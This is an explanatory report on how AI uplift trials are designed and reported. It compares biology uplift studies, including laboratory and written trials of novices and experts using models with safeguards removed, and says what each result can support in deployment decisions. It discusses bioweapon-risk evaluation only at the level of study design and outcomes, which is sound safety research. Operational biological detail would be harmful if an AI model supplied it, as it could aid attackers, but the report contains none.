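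People can also pass on what they learn. A student with the checklist may tell a classmate to look for drainage holes. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole classes, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey, but classmates resemble one another, so each extra student adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the size of a class and ρ measures how alike classmates' results are, from 0 to 1. With classes of 25 and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.2, and the 91 people per group become about 200.

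### Pay, time and expectations

Participants paid a flat fee may not try as hard as a real person with a dying plant or an attacker with a plan. Paying for correct answers makes effort more realistic, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. The charity could pay a bonus for correct diagnoses only to participants who follow the rules. It should offer the same bonus in every group and publish the amount.

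A time limit can decide the result. The guided form that Agarwal and colleagues tested added about 16 minutes to a task. Such a form would leave people little time to use the answer in a half-hour trial, but it might help if they had an afternoon. Researchers can record when each person finishes and report success at several points, such as 15 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours. A pilot shows whether the limit is reasonable. If nearly everyone fails, as in the wet-lab biology trial, where few people in either group completed the whole workflow, researchers can learn little about the effect on final success. Several practitioners therefore recommended scoring the steps of a long task as well as its end. The charity could score whether people noticed the wet soil, even if they then named the wrong cause.

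A trial usually can't hide from people whether they are using a chatbot. Those who have one may try harder because they expect to do well, and those who don't may give up, or work harder to prove a point. Promising everyone access after the trial might reduce the disappointment. This problem affects the comparison between the two groups with the model less, because both have a chatbot and needn't know that the charity is testing the checklist.

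Graders don't need to know which tools each participant had. In the plant trial, they would see only the written diagnoses, in random order and without group labels. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests using more than one grader and setting a minimum level of agreement in advance. Graders may still recognise a chatbot's style in a long answer, which is a reason to ask participants for short ones.

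### Learning from one task to the next

Researchers can save money by having each person do several tasks under different conditions. Each participant then serves as their own comparison, so differences in ability between people matter less. But people improve with practice, so if everyone used plain chat first and the checklist second, the checklist would look better even if it had no effect.

The usual remedy is to vary the order so that each condition comes equally often in each position. This spreads the effect of practice evenly, but it doesn't help if what people learn from one condition changes how they use another. Someone who has used the checklist on one plant will probably look for drainage holes in the next, even without it. Suppose people with plain chat succeed 30% of the time if they start with it and 40% if they have already used the checklist, while people with the checklist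 always succeed 50% of the time. Averaged over both orders, plain chat scores 35%, so the checklist's effect seems to be 15 points instead of 20.

The charity can check for this by analysing only each person's first task, though that loses the savings. Giving each person only one condition is safer when a scaffold teaches people something, but researchers can't easily tell in advance which scaffolds will. In the robotics courses, the Socratic tutor seemed to teach people something and the form didn't.

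### Holding the model fixed and changing the scaffold

A medical chatbot that must ask about current medicines before answering will behave differently from the same model without that rule. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, use this kind of case to argue that tests of a model can't settle how a product built on it will behave. They write the behaviour of a product as

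B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the scaffolding and C is the context, including who uses it and for what. If only M is known, B could be many things. They also examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scores whether a model's answer helps the user check it.

They propose a user study that holds the model fixed and compares four conditions.

- *Plain chat*: the model answers directly.
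- *Clarification first*: the model asks for missing details before it answers.
- *Plan and confirm*: the model proposes a plan, and the user approves or changes it.
- *Evaluation support*: the model adds its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer.

Each participant would use all four, in varying order, on tasks with requirements the user never states, such as planning a trip for someone with dietary needs. The researchers would measure whether the result met those requirements, who noticed and corrected mistakes, whether participants' confidence matched the model's accuracy, and whether participants could explain afterwards what the system had done. These measures would show more about how a scaffold works than a success rate alone.

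Nobody has run this study yet, but Vishwarupe and colleagues did a pilot without human participants. They wrote 15 medical, legal and technical questions, 12 of which lacked important details. They gave each question to three models under four sets of instructions matching the study's four conditions, which produced 180 transcripts. Two coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities. These are the average scores on the 12 incomplete questions for how well the answer helped the user check it.

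| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Clarification first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Plan and confirm | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Evaluation support | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The evaluation-support instructions raised Claude's score to the maximum on every question but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama scored highest with no special instructions, though the differences between its conditions could be due to chance. The plan-and-confirm instructions also worked on Claude, which scored 1.50 for letting the user steer, but Llama scored zero for this in all 60 of its transcripts.

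This is good evidence that one set of instructions can affect models very differently, at least for Claude. The result for GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because the paper also prints an illustrative GPT-4o conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which the model gives its confidence, its assumptions and several ways to check the answer. GPT-4o can evidently do what the instructions asked, so other wording might have worked in the test. The coders scored only what the models wrote, so the pilot can't show whether people would have checked anything.

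Even so, the pilot suggests checking the scaffold before any trial with people. The charity can run the model on a few dozen questions with and without the scaffold, then have someone read the transcripts without knowing which is which. If the model behaves the same either way, the charity should fix the scaffold before it pays 182 people to test two nearly identical chatbots. It should repeat this check whenever it changes the model.

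The proposed study would measure the effect of each scaffold, but because every participant has the model, it can't measure uplift or show how much of the benefit a printed list of questions would have provided. Adding two groups without the model, one with such a list and one with nothing, would turn part of the study into a two-by-two trial.

### Reporting the conditions

One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that the reports AI companies publish about their models often don't make clear what an uplift study involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

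STREAM is meant to fix this for benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and wrote 28 criteria for what a company's report should disclose, including three on elicitation. A report gets full, half or no credit on each criterion.

- Which exact version of the model did the evaluators test?
- Which safeguards were active, and how did the evaluators adapt their elicitation?
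- Which elicitation techniques did they use, in sufficient detail?

A report gets partial credit on the first of these for naming the versions tested and stating whether each was the released one and had the full safeguards. If the evaluators tested only an earlier or different version, full credit also requires an estimate of how its capabilities differ from those of the released model. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether a low score applies to the released model.

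When evaluators compare a model with people, STREAM asks them to report who those people were, how the evaluators recruited them and elicited their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. Its summary checklist has no item on participants' skill with AI, because in a benchmark the model works alone. McCaslin and colleagues give preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix, but warn that the 28 criteria aren't sufficient for them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more specific guidance on participants' skill. It asks researchers to record previous use of AI tools, AI literacy and attitudes to AI before assigning participants to groups, and to report how the groups compare.

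STREAM also asks evaluators to report which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they decided this before the test. Researchers running an uplift trial could, for example, announce before the trial that they will treat the result as reassuring only if the top of the confidence interval is below 5 points. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the company can leave it out of the public report and show it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report what it saw.

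Disclosure doesn't make a study good, since a report can get full marks on STREAM for clearly describing a badly flawed test. The trial guidelines also prescribe how to run the study, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and a small team would struggle to meet all 33. Any team can report a short list of conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept "not measured" as an answer in their reporting template, which is better than leaving a line out.

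- **Purpose:** the decision that the trial informs, the target user and the effort level.
- **Participants:** subject knowledge and skill with language models in each group, measured before assignment, and how the researchers recruited them.
- **Model:** exact version, dates of use, settings such as reasoning effort, and which safeguards were on.
- **Scaffold:** the full text of templates, checklists and hidden instructions, who wrote them, and which facts about the task they contain.
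- **Comparison:** what people without the model could use, and whether they got the non-AI part of the scaffold.
- **Training:** its content and length in each group.
- **Limits:** tools, time, computing budget and pay.
- **Changes:** any update to the model, the interface or the rules during the trial.
- **Compliance:** how many people in each group used the model and the scaffold, and how the researchers know.
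- **Scoring:** the main measure, who graded it, whether they knew the groups, and how often they agreed.
- **Results:** the number of people assigned, the number who dropped out and the success rate in every group, with confidence intervals for the differences and the interaction.
- **Scope:** the users, tasks, models and interfaces to which the result applies.

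## What biology uplift trials found under different elicitation conditions

Trials of novice uplift in biology differ in almost every condition on that list, and their results seem to conflict. In one trial published in February 2026, novices with language models did no better on a series of laboratory tasks than novices with the internet alone. In another published the same month, access to models more than tripled the share of biology questions novices got right. Both trials used models from 2025, which are now well behind the best available. Developers use such trials to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they need to know whether the disagreement comes from the tasks, the way people used the models, the models themselves or chance.

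### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is the full paper, and *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is a short summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from biological fields. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. The virus was a safe one that can't reproduce on its own.

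Participants with access to language models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including two released partway through the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs developers use to block dangerous requests.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The paper describes the treatment as access "with LLM training", which could suggest that only one group took the course. Both groups took it, so the trial measures the effect of access alone among people with the same basic training.

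The main measure was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
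| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one in cell growing came close (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell growing was significant, at 80% compared with 63%. That result deserves less weight, because leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

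The researchers also tracked how far people got. At 21 of 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had reached that point. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task are linked. If a few more people with models start a task, that group may stay ahead at every later step without any further help from the models.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). Access may therefore somewhat reduce a novice's chance of success, or more than double it.

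### Why so few finishers leave so much doubt

The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) expected 12% and 27%.

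If access to a model doubled the success rate, a group of 76 would have 29 successes instead of 14 at the rate the researchers assumed, but 10 instead of 5 at the rate they observed. A difference of five people can easily arise by chance. The researchers calculate that at the observed rate they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the method used for the plant trial, detecting a doubled success rate would take about 320 people per group.

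The main result also depended on a handful of people who completed all three core tasks. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have completed all three tasks. The actual rates were about two to three times as high, so the same people tended to succeed at both. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can substantially change a result like this.

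In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the researchers had balanced the groups only by morning and afternoon session. The follow-up could reduce this problem by balancing the groups on ability before assignment.

### How participants used the models

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of these participants never uploaded an image, even though most of the models could interpret photographs, which might have helped with unfamiliar equipment. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

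Neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells. The researchers take this as evidence against the simple idea that more chatting leads to better results. The evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. The estimate is also imprecise, with an odds ratio for heavier use of 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73).

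The models' own mistakes hurt participants' results considerably. When participants had to choose materials for assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong supplies. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the study's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

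*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* warns that these results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with scaffolding and tools built around the models. The trial measured what lightly trained people got from ordinary access in the summer of 2025. It didn't test whether a guided interface would have led more of them to upload photographs, or whether an error check would have caught the wrong sequences.

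### Written tasks with several models

Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities, tested novices entirely on a computer. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did long coding tasks, usually one each. Everyone in the model condition could use several models and compare their answers.

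Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

The table gives average scores. Blank cells are scores that the researchers didn't collect or didn't print as numbers.

| Test | Novices with models | Novices without models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% | |
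| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | | | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | | | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one coding task | 77.8% | 16.7% | | |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% | | |

On the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored higher than experts, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The same ten novices supplied the answers for the first five rows of the table, so a different ten might have done noticeably better or worse.

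Novices clearly beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model may be especially valuable for open-ended questions, but there are other possible explanations. The test had only 18 questions, each answered by one participant, and a few participants found questions that someone had posted in full online. The novices also had up to four hours per question, while the models answered from a single prompt with no worked examples. With better elicitation, a model might have matched the novices' score. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices beat the average model by only 0.2 points.

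On most of the other tests, the best model alone did better than novices using models. This interaction gap resembles the one in the Oxford medical study. From participants' notes, Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Some participants were therefore probably rejecting good answers, which may help explain the gap. But blind trust would also have been risky. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45%, compared with about 35% for people without models at the same level of confidence.

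### The task where everyone had the key paper

Long-Form Virology was the longest task, at up to 13 hours, and the only one of the eight tests on which models didn't help. The researchers gave every participant the published paper that the task was based on. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper removed most of what a model could have contributed. Everyone started with the right source and only had to interpret it, whereas on other tasks novices first had to find the right source, a search that a model can speed up. If this explanation is right, some of the uplift on written tasks comes from saving people a search they could have done themselves with more time.

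The explanation is plausible but untested. Only about 15 people did this task, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. A two-by-two trial would test it by giving the paper to half of the people with model access and half of those without.

The scores of the models working alone are a poor comparison for the novices' scores on this task, for three reasons. The models didn't receive the paper, although they had web access and consistently found suitable sources. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The novices' instructions also left out a section that accounted for 3 of the 10 grading criteria in the last part, so the researchers graded novices on the other seven. Both groups of novices had the same incomplete instructions, so the omission doesn't explain why the uplift disappeared.

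### The Los Alamos pilot and the case for description

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, with a "deep research" mode that searches for sources.

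| | With ChatGPT | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These results favour the model, but ten people are far too few to establish that it helped. If four of the ten would have finished on the first attempt whatever they used, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck, sometimes by helping them word another prompt, so the study doesn't show what either group could have done without that help.

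Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather studies record what goes wrong at each stage and how people use the model, so that researchers learn how uplift happens.

The researchers' observations can help a designer improve an interface, and a comparison of success rates would have missed them. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that took visual and audio input and answered aloud. The researchers had expected untrained people to prefer this version, but volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one. ChatGPT o1 with deep research seemed to solve these problems, but its long answers slowed people down.

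But watching ten people can't show how common a problem is, or whether the model helps overall. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rough rule for choosing the number of people with the model: divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a very determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this gives at least 100 people, which they consider a reasonable start for detecting successes that happen about 1% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one such success among 100 people is

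1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The study would therefore miss it more than a third of the time. About 300 people would be needed for a 95% chance.

They also say that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from uplift studies. But developers have to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to apply. A trial can provide both a yes-or-no answer and more detailed evidence, as the eight-week study did by comparing success rates and tracking each step.

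### Developers' own trials

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early written trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Everyone had the internet, and some people in each group also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version that didn't refuse requests, while the students used the standard version. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is so old.

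Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports much larger effects with newer models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attempt to acquire a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, which Anthropic attributes to weaker models.

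In 2024 Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people and saw no sign of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, so the model had little room to help. The eight-week trial had the opposite problem because its core tasks were so hard that almost nobody finished them.

Anthropic applied its stricter safety level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. This is a much weaker claim than that the model had been shown to help them.

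Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight developers published about such tests. They found Anthropic's reports the most detailed, but couldn't tell how it had chosen its thresholds for the planning trial. One threshold seemed to be five times the internet group's score of 25%, or 125%, and Anthropic didn't say what range of scores was possible. It also kept the grading criteria private. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed criteria could help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores seems harmless.

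Ho and Berg also point out that written trials don't test hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, because the evidence made the danger plausible and nothing ruled it out. They give more weight to outside evaluators than to developers, who may have an incentive to test or report too little.

Newer trials by Anthropic have focused on experts. Biologists with PhDs who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those who used only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that Opus and the newer Mythos helped such experts work much faster and write better plans for complex experiments. But every plan contained at least one critical error, and the models' output sometimes encouraged ideas that couldn't work.

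Hindustan Times also mentions a December 2025 finding from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. The finding doesn't show whether novices could get the same protocols from the models or carry them out.

### The conditions compared

| Trial | People | Task | Access to models | Result |
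|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Written | GPT-4, in a version without refusals for the biologists and the standard version for the students | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people | Basic laboratory work | A version of Claude | No uplift seen; both groups did well |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people with no laboratory experience | Three-day laboratory procedure, two attempts | ChatGPT o1 with deep research; staff helped people who were stuck | 4 of 5 finished, compared with 3 of 5 |
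| Anthropic, 2025 | Non-experts | Written plan, up to two days | Claude 4 models without safeguards | Much higher scores and fewer critical mistakes |
| Active Site | 153 novices | 39 four-hour laboratory sessions | Models from three developers without safety classifiers; four-hour course for both groups | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 novices and 47 people with technical backgrounds | Written and coding tasks, up to 13 hours | Several models with safeguards; some people had experience with prompts | About 17% correct, compared with 5% |
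| Anthropic, recent models | Biologists with PhDs | Written virology plans | Opus and Mythos | Faster work and better plans, all with critical errors |

These trials varied the model, the participants and the task, but none isolated the effect of scaffolding by comparing plain chat with a guided interface or an error-checking layer.

### Why the two largest trials disagree

Part of the explanation is probably that laboratory work requires manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach in writing, but the results for individual tasks don't fit this neatly. People with models had their largest lead in growing cells, which depends heavily on hands-on technique. They had no lead in assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right sequences and materials at a desk, so the models also failed to help with some of the thinking.

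A better explanation may be how long a mistake goes unnoticed. On a multiple-choice question, a wrong suggestion affects only one answer, and a novice can compare it with the other options. In a laboratory, someone who accepts the wrong materials may spend days on an experiment before it fails, and then has to find out why. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

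Weak elicitation probably lowered the results of both trials. Many participants in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, and many in the question-answering trial did worse than the best model alone. Because both trials had this problem, it doesn't by itself explain why only one found a large uplift. It could explain the difference only if laboratory work requires more skill in using a model, which is possible, but neither trial tested it.

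Model strength isn't a good explanation either, because people in both trials could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group even faced fewer safeguards.

The laboratory results could have missed a modest benefit by chance, but probably not one as large as in the written trial. Zhang and colleagues' result corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.5, while the pooled laboratory estimate has an upper limit of 2.62. This comparison relies on a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing the data, but the ordinary confidence interval for the main measure (0.24 to 2.62) also excludes 3.5.

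The comparison groups also differed. Laboratory participants without models had 156 hours to find good videos and written instructions, while novices answering questions without models often had 90 minutes. On Long-Form Virology, where the comparison group had the key paper and many hours, the uplift disappeared. Perhaps models help most when people lack the time or skill to find a good source. But on the written tests, the scores of people without models barely improved as they spent more time, which counts against this explanation. They may have needed days rather than hours, or lacked the background to use what they found.

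Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same novices first write a plan and then carry it out, with or without a model at each stage. If people with models wrote much better plans but did no better in the laboratory, manual skill would be the likely obstacle. If their plans were no better, the problem would be the models' answers or how people used them.

### Novices or experts?

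Some people who work on biosecurity argue that novice uplift is the wrong measure of the most serious risk. Experts ask better questions and recognise more of a model's mistakes, so they should benefit from a new capability well before novices do. If developers add safeguards only when novices start to succeed, the safeguards may come years too late to stop experts. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in the sciences, and US investigators blamed a senior biodefence researcher for the anthrax letters of 2001.

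The reply is that there are vastly more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would want to kill huge numbers of people, whatever their education. Among 300 million Americans, that makes 300 people, but among 200,000 biologists with PhDs it makes 0.2. Even if every such expert succeeded, novices would be the larger danger once their chance of success passed

0.2 / 300 ≈ 0.07%

or about one in 1,500. A trial with 76 people per group couldn't come close to measuring a probability that small.

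This calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to cause such harm and to try. The historical cases suggest that this may be wrong, but there are too few to estimate a better figure. The calculation also leaves out how much damage each attack would do, and an expert could probably do more. It is therefore a reason to keep studying novices, but it doesn't affect the point about timing. A developer needs tests with experts for early warning, and tests with novices to learn when the danger has spread to many more people.

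The evidence that experts gain more than novices is thin. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but neither gain was statistically significant, and only the experts had the version of GPT-4 without refusals. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that measures uplift among experts. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field lacks good data on whether models help laboratory experts more than "AI power users", people who are very good at using models. A trial could test this by recruiting people with laboratory expertise, people skilled at using models, people with both skills and people with neither.

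Many people have a biology degree but little laboratory practice, which places them between novices and experts. The participants in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* were close to this group, since half came from biological fields. They were also close to the people Anthropic had in mind for ASL-3, so a trial with novices is a reasonable test for that decision.

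### What each result can support in a deployment decision

| Evidence | Decision it can support | Decision it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Doubting that mid-2025 models, used without scaffolding, made typical novices several times more successful | Clearing a newer model, a specialised interface or the release of a model's weights |
| Zhang and colleagues' written tests | Keeping safeguards on models that give novices substantial help with biology questions | Claiming that the same novices could do the laboratory work |
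| The Los Alamos pilot | Choosing what to observe in a larger trial, and which interface problems to look for | Assigning a risk level to a model |
| Anthropic's written trials with non-experts | Adding safeguards as a precaution | Claiming that the plans would work in practice |
| Trials with PhD-level biologists | Extending safeguards and monitoring to trained users | Dismissing the risk because the plans had errors, since experts could revise them |
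| OpenAI's 2024 trial | None about a current model | Any claim about current models |

A developer can justify a precaution if it has a reason to think that serious uplift is plausible, and the written trials provide one. Justifying the removal of a safeguard takes much more evidence, because the result must be precise enough to exclude a dangerous uplift.

The published counts from the laboratory trial imply that the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models than without, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −10 to 7 points. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but it did not rule out dangerous uplift. For example, if a developer had promised to treat the result as reassuring only if the top of the interval was below 5 points, the trial would have failed that test.

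Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices completed the core tasks. Five of the nine who did so had no access to models. Their success doesn't measure uplift, but it does help show how hard the work is. Guarding against people who can do the work without models would require protections that don't depend on AI companies, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

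Laboratory results also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months it took to publish the trial, and Torres thinks they are less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences, which was one of the main obstacles for participants in 2025. Models will probably have improved again by the time the follow-up trial, planned for later in 2026, is published. A developer that wants laboratory evidence about its next model would need the participants, tasks and laboratory ready before training ends.
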